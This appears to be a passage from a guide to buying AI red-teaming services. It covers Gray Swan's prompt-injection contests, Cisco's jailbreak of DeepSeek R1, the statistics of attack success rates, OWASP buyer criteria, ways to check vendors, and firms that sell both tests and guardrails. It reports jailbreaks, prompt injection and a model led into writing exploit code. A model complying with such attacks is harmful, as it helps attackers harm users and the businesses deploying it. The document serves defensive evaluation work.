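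A successful attack isn't necessarily a new flaw. In the March 2026 results, one participant made 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A better unit might be one model failing in one scenario. The 2025 contest had at most 968 such failures (22 models times 44 scenarios), so the prize money came to at least $177 for each.

The price per successful attack is probably rising as models improve. Indirect Prompt Injection Black offered seven and a half times as much prize money as the earlier prompt injection contest. If it produced the same number of successful attacks, each one cost about $35 in prizes.

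### Crowds and automated tools

Gray Swan's own contests can't show whether people find more than software does, because the 2025 rules banned automated tools and the March 2026 paper doesn't compare the crowd with an automated attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and HackAPrompt, another organiser of prize contests. The paper tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Automated methods that adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people together beat every defence they were given.

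The crowd beat the automated methods, but the comparison was not at equal cost. A crowd's score combines the best efforts of hundreds of people, and one inventive person is enough to defeat a defence. The automated methods also did well enough that it would make sense for a developer with a small budget to start with them, then pay people to attack the defences that held.

As with expert testers, the main reason to pay a crowd is to find new kinds of attack, which only a few people come up with. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attack templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They found five groups of templates, four of which each came from a single person. A developer that hires a crowd is therefore paying largely for the chance that it will include a few very good attackers.

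Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests in its benchmarks, which a program can run on each new model. These stored attacks become outdated, and some are unreliable from the start. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A developer whose model passes such a benchmark still needs someone to try new attacks on it.

### Gray Swan's ties to the companies it tests

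Besides the contests, Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises Shade, which attacks models automatically, and Cygnal, a guardrail. The firm has raised $40 million to expand its products for enterprises, and it names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Alarming contest results help to sell Cygnal. In the 2025 rules, Gray Swan promised participants that it would not train its defences on their attacks, which addresses one conflict of interest. But the tracker now includes results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the firm also appears to be grading its own product.

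Developers pay for private evaluations as well as prizes. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them more independence than an internal red team has, and findings they can cite in a model card (also called a system card). These private evaluations are second-party testing, whereas the public contests are closer to third-party testing, since participants choose their own attacks and don't know whose model they are attacking. Even so, the tested companies have a lot of influence on the contests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the prompt injection contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper about it.

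That influence has not produced results that obviously favor the sponsors. Meta supplied more of the paper's authors than any other developer, yet its model and Amazon's were among the more vulnerable when the researchers reran the successful attacks. The bigger worry is what the sponsors left out of the scenarios, because the results can't show that.

Other sponsors are possible. The security company CrowdStrike ran a $100,000 contest in August and September 2026, although it used the announcement to promote its own AI security product. ARIA, a British public research funder, plans contests with a multi-million-pound prize pool through its *Scaling Trust* programme to test whether agents can work together securely. ARIA doesn't depend on AI developers for its income.

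Gray Swan's closest tie is to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He told an interviewer at the time, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing" (The Bradford Era, 2024). A 2025 speaker biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, lists him as both Gray Swan's chief technical advisor and chair of OpenAI's safety and security committee. According to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), he still chaired the committee that November. The committee can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, so Kolter may have to weigh test results on OpenAI's models from a firm he helped found.

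The March 2026 paper lists Kolter as a senior author from Gray Swan. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, described the safety committee as part of its own board. Kolter very likely still holds both positions, but the latest clear evidence that he chairs the committee is more than a year old.

OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment. Readers can therefore take the tie into account, but the disclosure doesn't cover whether he steps aside when the committee considers Gray Swan's findings, or whether he has any say in what OpenAI buys from the firm. Gray Swan has an independence policy for its tracker and hides the models' names from participants. Hiding the names keeps the crowd from favouring a developer, but the firm's own staff choose the scenarios and know which model is which. The contest results show no sign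 of favouritism. Claude models did best in 2025 and in the March 2026 results, and an OpenAI model came first only in November.

When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, OpenAI announced that he would recuse himself in connection with his work as a senior technical advisor. Neither OpenAI nor Gray Swan appears to have announced anything as specific for Kolter. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, chose to divest from the firm in 2024.

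## Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1: jailbreak results published by vendors

Vendors also test models without being hired to. They pick a new model that is in the news, attack it and publish the success rate. In the best-known case, in January 2025, the American networking and security company Cisco announced that it had jailbroken R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on all 50 harmful requests it tried. R1 was less than two weeks old and had drawn wide attention because it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million.

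### How Cisco ran the test

The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco acquired in 2024. According to Cisco's post of January 31, 2025, they drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an algorithm searched for a jailbreak that would get the model to comply. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which it found one.

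Software judged whether each reply was a refusal, and people then checked the apparent jailbreaks. Cisco didn't explain how those people defined a successful reply, or whether useless instructions would count. Cisco set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero. It said the whole assessment cost less than $50. It didn't state how many attempts the algorithm could make on each request, although that number strongly affects the result.

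The method was similar to the one in AI Defense, a product that Cisco sells to companies. Cisco ends the post's summary by recommending third-party guardrails, which AI Defense also supplies. According to Cisco's data sheet, the product attacks a client's model and then generates guardrails to fit the weaknesses it finds.

### How the press repeated the figure

News sites picked up the result within days. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* gave R1 "a zero out of 50", and Gizmodo ran the headline *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers*. The coverage repeated the figure correctly, but some of it misdescribed the test. Dyos (2025) wrote in Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that Cisco had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. HarmBench supplies harmful requests, which Cisco's algorithm turned into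 jailbreaks. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Lacks Filters When Recommending Questionable Tutorials* attributed 50 failed tests to a different vendor, Adversa, apparently by mistake.

Later results from HELM, a set of benchmarks run by Stanford University, suggest that R1 usually refused dangerous requests when asked directly, though Cisco had shown that it gave way under attack. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives R1 a score of 0.98 out of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of plain dangerous requests. Gizmodo illustrated Cisco's test with a plain request for a script to talk someone into a conspiracy theory, which could leave readers thinking that R1 would do anything it was asked.

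Dyos compared R1 only with OpenAI's model, which had a 26% failure rate. Gizmodo also mentioned the 96% failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1, which makes R1's result look much less unusual.

### What 50 prompts can show

Cisco tested six models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* names all six but gives only a range of 36% to 96% for the four other than R1 and OpenAI's o1. The table adds a 95% interval to each of the four rates that the press reported exactly. Each interval is the range of true rates across all of HarmBench that would be reasonably consistent with a result on 50 randomly chosen requests.

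| Model | Requests jailbroken | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| Second most resistant model | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16–40% |

The model at 36% was either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other two were between 36% and 96%.

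R1 failed on all 50 requests tested, but it might not fail on all 400. If its true failure rate were 93%, it would still fail on 50 out of 50 about 2.7% of the time (0.93⁵⁰), and at lower rates the result becomes hard to attribute to luck. So R1 was certainly very weak against this algorithm, and clearly weaker than o1-preview or the model with a 36% failure rate.

There is very little evidence that DeepSeek R1 was weaker than Llama 3.1, because their results differ by only two requests. If two equally weak models refused only two requests between them, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time. The order of the two most resistant models is also uncertain, because they are ten percentage points apart and the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points. A request-by-request comparison might narrow the margin if both models faced the same 50 requests, but Cisco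 broke its results down only by type of harm.

The test can't support Cisco's further suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", because the model from Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, did about as badly. A reader commenting on the post asked how confident Cisco was in the claim and offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no effort into safety.

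### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Cisco's test at least used the same algorithm on all six models, but buyers who compare one vendor's rate with another's don't have even that consistency. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same thing and each measures it accurately. They compare a common mistake to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one.

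That mistake is easiest to make when vendors allow different numbers of attempts. The pass@k measure in OWASP's manual equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Two vendors could run the same attack on the same model and correctly publish success rates of 1% and 63%.

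Chouldechova and colleagues found this in published research. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Huang's method generated 392 replies to each request and selected the most promising one, while the rival method generated only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge.

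This makes Cisco's 100% hard to interpret. Suppose the algorithm could make 100 independent attempts at each request. A model that refused 95% of individual attempts would then have about a 74% chance of failing on all 50 requests. R1 may have been far weaker than that, but the published figure can't settle it. (Real attempts aren't independent either. At temperature zero, sending the same words again gets much the same reply, so an algorithm has to keep changing them.)

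Judges distort the comparison in a less visible way. A judge misses some real successes and wrongly counts some failures, so the expected rate is:

measured rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

Two models that attackers beat equally often can get different measured rates if the judge makes different errors on each. Suppose the true rate is 50% for both. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and miscounts 30%, which gives 60%. The first model looks much safer, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance. They recommend that testers publish the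 judge's error rates separately for each model, which few do.

Some requests that test sets label as harmful are harmless. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A model that answers the other nine still gets a worse safety score.

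Finally, testers use different versions and settings, and R1's results vary widely. On HELM's version of HarmBench, R1 scored 0.47 out of 1, where a model that failed completely would score near zero, and xAI's Grok 4 did worse at 0.40. Protect AI's *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models* found success rates above 70% in several categories of attack. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines later in 2025. Its parent agency, NIST, reports that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. None of these tests reproduces Cisco's exactly, but they all indicate that R1 was easy to jailbreak. CAISI's result is the most useful confirmation because CAISI doesn't sell guardrails, although a US agency isn't disinterested when it compares American and Chinese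 models.

### What other vendors published, and what they were selling

Protect AI used Recon, its own attack software, to rate R1 as high risk, Alibaba's newly released Qwen3 as medium and models from OpenAI and Anthropic as low. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security software, published its own red-teaming results on R1. In Capacity Media's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals*, Enkrypt's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, sensibly calls guardrails and continuous monitoring essential for anyone using the model.

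Vendors also publish permanent leaderboards alongside these one-off announcements. CalypsoAI uses its Inference Red-Team product to rank models on its own index, and advertises the rankings as "the only tools that help you find the safest model". A company can't check such an index without the attacks and the judge used to produce it, which are part of what the vendor sells.

Cisco now has a leaderboard too, and discloses more about it than most vendors do about theirs. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley write that half of a model's score comes from single prompts and half from attacks that develop over a conversation. They tested models without added guardrails, but concede that some cloud providers apply filters that a tester can't switch off. They also say that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

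The fullest account of the data is a report on 15 closed models from May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts, 40 times as many as in the R1 test, so the margin of error on those rates is at most about two points. The two kinds of attack ranked the models very differently:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
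| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-prompt attacks far better than Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite resisted conversational attacks better, so the choice between them depends on which attacks a buyer is more worried about. The leaderboard's formula ranks GPT-5.4 higher, with a score of about 86% ("Excellent") even though nearly a quarter of the conversational attacks worked. Nova 2 Lite scores about 79% ("Good"). Settings also affect the results. When Conley and Chang turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of conversational attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%.

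The report discloses most of its weaknesses. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they tend to work, so the rates don't estimate how often real users succeed. Conley and Chang don't say how much of the judging was done by humans or how often the judges agreed. They also calculate the margins of error for conversations as if every attack were independent, but the data contain about five attacks per conversation. For a model with a rate of 25%, this gives a margin of roughly four percentage points. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margin could be twice that.

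The report omits the prompts and judging rules that an outsider would need to repeat Cisco's test. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the report concludes that security "has to move outside the model", into guardrails, monitoring and red teaming. That conclusion may well be right, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it because its AI Defense product covers much of that list.

Better disclosure hasn't stopped misleading press coverage either. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) put an 88% success rate in a headline about biological weapons. The figure appears to be the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, across every kind of harmful request.

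FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, uses a measure that is harder to misread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its July 2026 announcement, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The estimated cost accounts for repeated attempts, though it still depends on the skill of FAR.AI's testers.

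### A jailbreak claim that took a model offline

A success rate also doesn't measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, a question that became important after Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until July 1 and lost nearly three weeks of sales.

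Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is an interested party's account, but it describes a check that most jailbreak announcements lack. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The jailbreak was real, but by Anthropic's account it gave an attacker almost nothing new. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official took a harsher view and blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

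Amazon wasn't promoting a red-teaming product, though it does sell access to Claude through its cloud service and makes the competing Nova models. It has since joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Cisco's 100% result for R1 is mainly relevant to the number of tasks and the effort needed. It doesn't show whether R1's answers contained anything people couldn't have got from Llama 3.1.

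### The case for publishing anyway

Despite these faults, the public is better off with Cisco's test than without it. Most paid red teaming stays confidential, and a developer's own safety claims are hard to check. Cisco's post was free to read and came out while companies were deciding whether to adopt R1. The test cost under $50, so many of those companies could have afforded to run something similar themselves. The travel company couldn't have used the result to choose between the two most resistant models, but it would have learned not to put R1 in front of customers without other protection. CAISI's later results suggest this would have been the right lesson.

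Whether publication gets flaws fixed depends on the developer. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. DeepSeek's record is mixed. It quickly patched a separate flaw that had exposed its chatbot's standing instructions, according to SecurityWeek. But the version of R1 that failed 94% of the time in CAISI's test was an update from May 2025, four months after Cisco's post. In 2026 FAR.AI attacked a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

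Other developers' models can also be jailbroken. In November 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack. Companies can download models like R1 and run them themselves, so releasing a repaired version doesn't replace the copies already in use. The companies running those copies have to add their own protection, which Cisco and other companies sell.

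## The OWASP buyer's criteria: judging the quality and coverage of a paid test

Cisco published its test of R1, so outsiders could argue over it. A company that pays for a private test gets a report few others will see, so it has to decide for itself how far to trust the findings. In February 2026 OWASP published a free guide for such buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. The guide covers expert firms and attack software, and is meant to help buyers tell thorough testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings.

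### What the criteria ask of a vendor

OWASP divides AI systems into simple and advanced, and expects vendors to test the two kinds differently. The table draws on Help Net Security's account of the guide.

| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Chatbots, staff assistants, search over company documents | Agents that use tools, groups of agents that work together |
| Tests to expect | Long hostile conversations, invented personas, documents that hijack the search results | Corrupted tool inputs, false memories, attacks that spread between agents, ordinary users reaching administrators' tools |
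| What to measure | Rates of jailbreaks, guardrail bypasses and false answers; severity of leaks | Rates of unsafe tool calls, tool errors and contamination between agents |

The travel company's assistant can issue refunds, so a vendor should test it as an advanced system even if the company thinks of it as a chatbot. The German security-testing firm usd (2026) criticises OWASP's split because even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. A buyer would do better to list everything its system can read and do, then ask how the vendor will test each item.

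The guide also has a short checklist for executives. Good signs include attacks that the vendor can reproduce over several turns of conversation, custom tests that find something new, and reports that connect technical failures to business harm. OWASP tells buyers to be wary of vendors that pass off a stock library of jailbreaks as original work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or read only what the model writes without checking what the model's tools did. OWASP also distrusts security scores from vendors that won't explain how they calculate severity.

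Other criteria are practical. A vendor should have a safe place to try destructive actions and logs for replaying multi-step attacks. It should also say specifically how long it keeps a client's prompts and whether it passes them to another company's model.

A buyer can check some of this before signing, for example by asking the vendor to replay an attack from an earlier job with the client's details removed. But most of the criteria describe what a vendor can do, so a vendor could meet all of them and still assign the travel company two overworked junior testers for a week.

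### Who wrote them

OWASP's web page for the criteria lists no authors. The guide comes from OWASP's red-teaming initiative, and OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists Jason Ross and Sonu Kumar as the initiative's leads. Ross works on product security at Salesforce.

Vendors help fund OWASP's wider AI security project. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* lists HiddenLayer and Straiker among the financial sponsors, and OWASP welcomed F5 and NeuralTrust as new sponsors in March 2026. Sponsors get their logos on the website and other promotion in return, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, which gives red-teaming research as an example of the work they fund. The project's core team includes Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros, who works for the AI security vendor Zenity (OWASP's *Core Team Member*).

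None of the criteria obviously favours a sponsor, and a vendor that sells packaged jailbreaks would fail several of them. If the sponsors influenced the guide, they more likely affected its emphasis. usd complains that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and experienced testers too little, though usd sells the work of experienced testers, so it isn't neutral either. Still, OWASP's criteria include connecting the tests to the client's software-release process, which a software company can do more easily than a small team of experts.

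usd also finds the guide too narrow, because attackers can reach an AI system through the website, app or database around it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It recommends that policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the client's field work alongside the technical team, and objects to treating red teaming as a contest to collect as many "gotcha" flags as possible. For the travel company, this might mean asking someone from the refunds department which mistakes would cost the most.

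### Why a clean report is hard to interpret

Suppose 100 travel companies have similar assistants, 50 of which have a serious flaw. If a strong vendor that catches the flaw 90% of the time tested all 100, it would give clean reports to the 50 sound assistants and five flawed ones, so about 9% of its clean reports would be wrong. A weak vendor that catches the flaw only 20% of the time would give clean reports to the 50 sound assistants and 40 flawed ones, so about 44% of its clean reports would be wrong.

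Clean reports from the two vendors would read much the same, with "no serious vulnerabilities found" in both. The weak vendor would also have more satisfied clients, since it would issue 90 clean reports and the strong vendor only 55. Clients learn slowly from experience how good a test was. They may go years without an attack, and when one comes, it may exploit something that changed after the test.

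Paid tests also vary widely in how many attacks they run. According to Expert Insights' *Top 10 AI Red Teaming Solutions*, a buyer's listing, the vendor Adversa AI offers a quick scan of 100 attacks that takes 30 to 60 minutes, and an advanced tier of 10,000 to 100,000 attacks. If each attack independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a weakness, the quick scan would miss it about nine times in ten, while 10,000 attacks would almost certainly find it.

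Buyers who can't judge quality tend to choose on price, which gives vendors little reason to do slower, more careful work. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how the government could support a high-quality market in outside checks on AI.

### Planting flaws for the vendor to find

A buyer can measure a vendor by planting flaws in a system and counting how many the vendor finds. An engineer at the travel company could make a copy of the assistant and plant 20 flaws in it. In one, the refund tool skips its checks on amounts under $10. In another, the assistant obeys instructions in the small print of a PDF. The engineer confirms that each flaw works and keeps the list secret. The vendor may know that flaws were planted, but not how many or where.

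If the vendor finds 13 of the 20 flaws, its detection rate is 65%. Twenty is a small sample, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The company can conclude that the vendor probably misses a good share of flaws like these, but it can't tell whether the vendor misses a fifth of them or more than half.

The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. Suppose the vendor found 26 flaws that nobody had planted. If it finds real flaws at the same 65% rate, the assistant had about 40 (26 ÷ 0.65), and the vendor missed about 14. The two ends of the interval give totals of about 32 and 60.

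The company could give the same copy to two vendors before choosing one. If the second vendor found 17 of the 20 flaws, its 85% would look much better than the first vendor's 65%. But the margin of error on that difference is roughly 26 percentage points, so the two could be equally good. Planting more flaws would narrow the uncertainty. Finding 65 out of 100, for example, gives an interval of 55% to 74%, but few companies will build 100 working flaws to evaluate a vendor.

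The bigger weakness of this method is that engineers can only plant flaws they have thought of. It is easy to remove a permission check from a refund tool, but much harder to make a model fail on one strange phrasing, which is the kind of flaw expert testers are supposed to find. The detection rate for unfamiliar flaws is therefore probably lower than the measured rate. A simple count also weights all flaws equally, though a vendor that finds the one route to unlimited refunds may be worth more than one that finds four extra ways to make the assistant swear.

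### Comparing what two teams find

A second check needs no planted flaws and works the way biologists count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A buyer can do the same with two teams that test the assistant independently.

Say the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found half of the flaws that the second team came across. If it found half of all the flaws, its 30 are half of the total, which must be about 60:

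estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 different flaws (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain unseen. This estimate is rough too. With a standard formula, the 95% interval for the total is about 48 to 84, or about 6 to 42 unseen flaws.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the flaws the first team found than the ones it missed. AI red teams often break this assumption because they start from the same material. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to collect their first attacks from a public repository or the set included with their tool, then adapt them to the system. Two teams that follow this advice will tend to find and miss the same flaws.

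The effect can be large. Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws. Public attacks can expose 40 of them, and finding the other 60 requires new attacks designed for this assistant.

| | Flaws that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attacks work | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Needs a new attack | 60 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

The first team finds 60% of the 40 easier flaws and the second finds 50%, so by chance they share 30%, or 12. They find so few of the harder flaws that they will usually share none. The totals are the same as before, and the formula again gives 60. But 58 flaws remain unseen, more than three times the estimate of 18. In the worst case, both teams run the same software and find the same 24 flaws, and the buyer concludes that there are no more.

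A buyer can reduce the problem by choosing teams that work differently, such as one that runs software and one that writes attacks by hand. The buyer can also exclude the flaws that a public attack would have found and compare only the rest. In this example, that leaves six flaws from one team and four from the other, with no overlap. The formula can't produce a total without overlap, but the lack of it suggests that neither team is close to finding everything.

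The two teams' findings can also overlap too little. If one team attacks only the chat box and the other only the inbox, they will find few of the same flaws however thorough they are, and the estimate will be much too high, so both teams need the same scope. The buyer also has to decide in advance what counts as the same flaw, because a team could list one weakness 20 times in slightly different words.

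### How much vendors differ

These checks matter more because nobody seems to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that tested several commercial vendors on the same target and counted what each found. Public leaderboards such as Cisco's rank the models under attack and don't cover the vendors.

There is better evidence on what particular tools can't do. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found that PyRIT, Microsoft's free attack software, can hold long hostile conversations and score the replies, but has no built-in way to run an agent, call the agent's tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. With PyRIT alone, the travel company could learn that its model agrees to an improper refund, but not whether the payment would go through. A buyer who took a clean PyRIT result as evidence that the refund system was secure would have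 the false sense of security that CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* warns about.

### Accreditation since August 2026

Until recently, buyers of AI security tests had no independent way to check that a vendor understood the technology, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. In August 2026, CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard and accreditation called Security Testing of AI. It covers firms that test systems built on language models and other generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told IoT Insider that offering AI security testing and "demonstrating the ability to deliver it effectively are two different things".

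The first four firms received the accreditation in November. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, lists them as New Zealand-founded Capture The Bug, Britain's Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, and Singapore's Swarmnetics. None of the startups that raised large sums in the summer of 2026 is among them, though the scheme is so new that this may mean little.

Buyers could easily confuse it with a different CREST scheme. In July 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for firms that use AI responsibly in their own security work, and Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* covers the first group to earn it. A firm with this accreditation might use AI to break into ordinary websites but never have tested a chatbot. A buyer should ask which of the two accreditations a vendor holds.

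Individual testers can also earn certificates. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) lists exams from the certification bodies CompTIA, ISACA and GIAC. These certificates and CREST's accreditation should help to screen out vendors with no relevant skills. They don't show how many of the flaws in the travel company's assistant a vendor will find, so an accredited vendor is still worth checking with planted flaws.

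### What a contract can require

Since quality is hard to judge from the final report, a buyer can ask for evidence of the work behind it. The most useful evidence is a log of every attempt, including the failures. *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), from Lambros's consultancy RockCyber, recommends recording the exact input, the full output, the version and settings of the system, the tester's level of access and the type of harm. With this log, the travel company could see that the vendor made 9,500 attempts through the chat box and only 500 through the inbox. It could then ask for more testing of the inbox, where Gray Swan's 2025 contest suggests that attacks are much more likely to succeed.

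The log also lets the buyer measure the judge's errors. Suppose an AI judge marks 40 of 10,000 attempts as successful. People usually check the severe findings, as OWASP advises, and this removes false alarms. It does nothing about successes that the judge missed, because nobody reads the other 9,960 replies. The contract could require reviewers to read 200 of those, chosen at random. If six turn out to be real successes, the judge has missed about 3%, or roughly 300 in the whole log, more than seven times the number in the report. (With a sample of 200, the true figure could be anywhere from about 140 to 640.)

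Vendors should also state what they didn't test. OWASP AI Exchange recommends agreeing on minimum coverage before the work starts, including which parts of the system to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. It counts any gap in coverage as a finding. The travel company's report might therefore list scanned attachments and memory that lasts longer than one conversation as untested. This takes the vendor very little effort, and it keeps executives from assuming that a clean report on the chat box covers the whole assistant.

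RockCyber advises buyers to decide before testing which findings would block a release, because a company that sets the threshold afterwards will choose one that lets it meet the launch date.

Finally, the contract can set a price for retesting after each change to the model. It should define a change broadly, since new standing instructions, a new tool or wider permissions can matter as much as a new version from the developer. Each retest should include an agreed number of new attacks and run on the version and settings that customers use. If the company plants flaws to check the vendor, it will need new ones each time, because the vendor has already seen the old ones.

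## Alice and Lakera: firms that sell both the test and the protection

After a red team reports a system's flaws, the client has to fix them, and many vendors also sell a product for that. Alice, the Israeli firm that tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, also sells guardrails and monitoring for systems in use. Lakera, a startup from Zurich and San Francisco that now belongs to the security company Check Point, sells both a testing product and a guardrail. Cisco and Gray Swan also sell both. If the travel company buys a test from one of these firms, the firm may well recommend its own product in the report.

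### Alice's archive of online abuse

Alice began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which helped social networks find fraud, extremist propaganda and coordinated manipulation. According to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, the firm watched how hostile groups changed their methods to get past each platform's defences. It stored what it learned in a database called Rabbit Hole. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, ActiveFence realised it could use the same records to test AI models, and in January 2026 it renamed itself Alice.

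Alice now uses the archive in both halves of its business. Rabbit Hole supplies the test cases that Alice runs against models before release, as SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) explains, and Alice's platform monitors the inputs and outputs of its enterprise clients' systems. In Alice's funding announcement (2026), Eric Levine of the investor Apax Digital describes a loop in which "attacks observed in the wild seed the tests, the tests tune the guardrails", and the behaviour of models in use informs both. Levine has an interest in describing an advantage that competitors would struggle to copy, but the mechanism is plausible because a filter needs examples of what to block.

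Apax Digital led Alice's $140 million round of August 2026, which brought its total funding to $280 million. The announcement gave no valuation, so estimates differ. Dina attributes the highest, close to $1 billion, to Alice's chief executive, and the lower ones, $700 million to $800 million, to the Israeli newspapers Calcalist and Globes. Alice says its annual recurring revenue is nearly $100 million and its AI business grew by more than 500% in two years. The revenue figure seems to include its older work for platforms such as TikTok and Meta, so it doesn't show how much Alice earns from AI.

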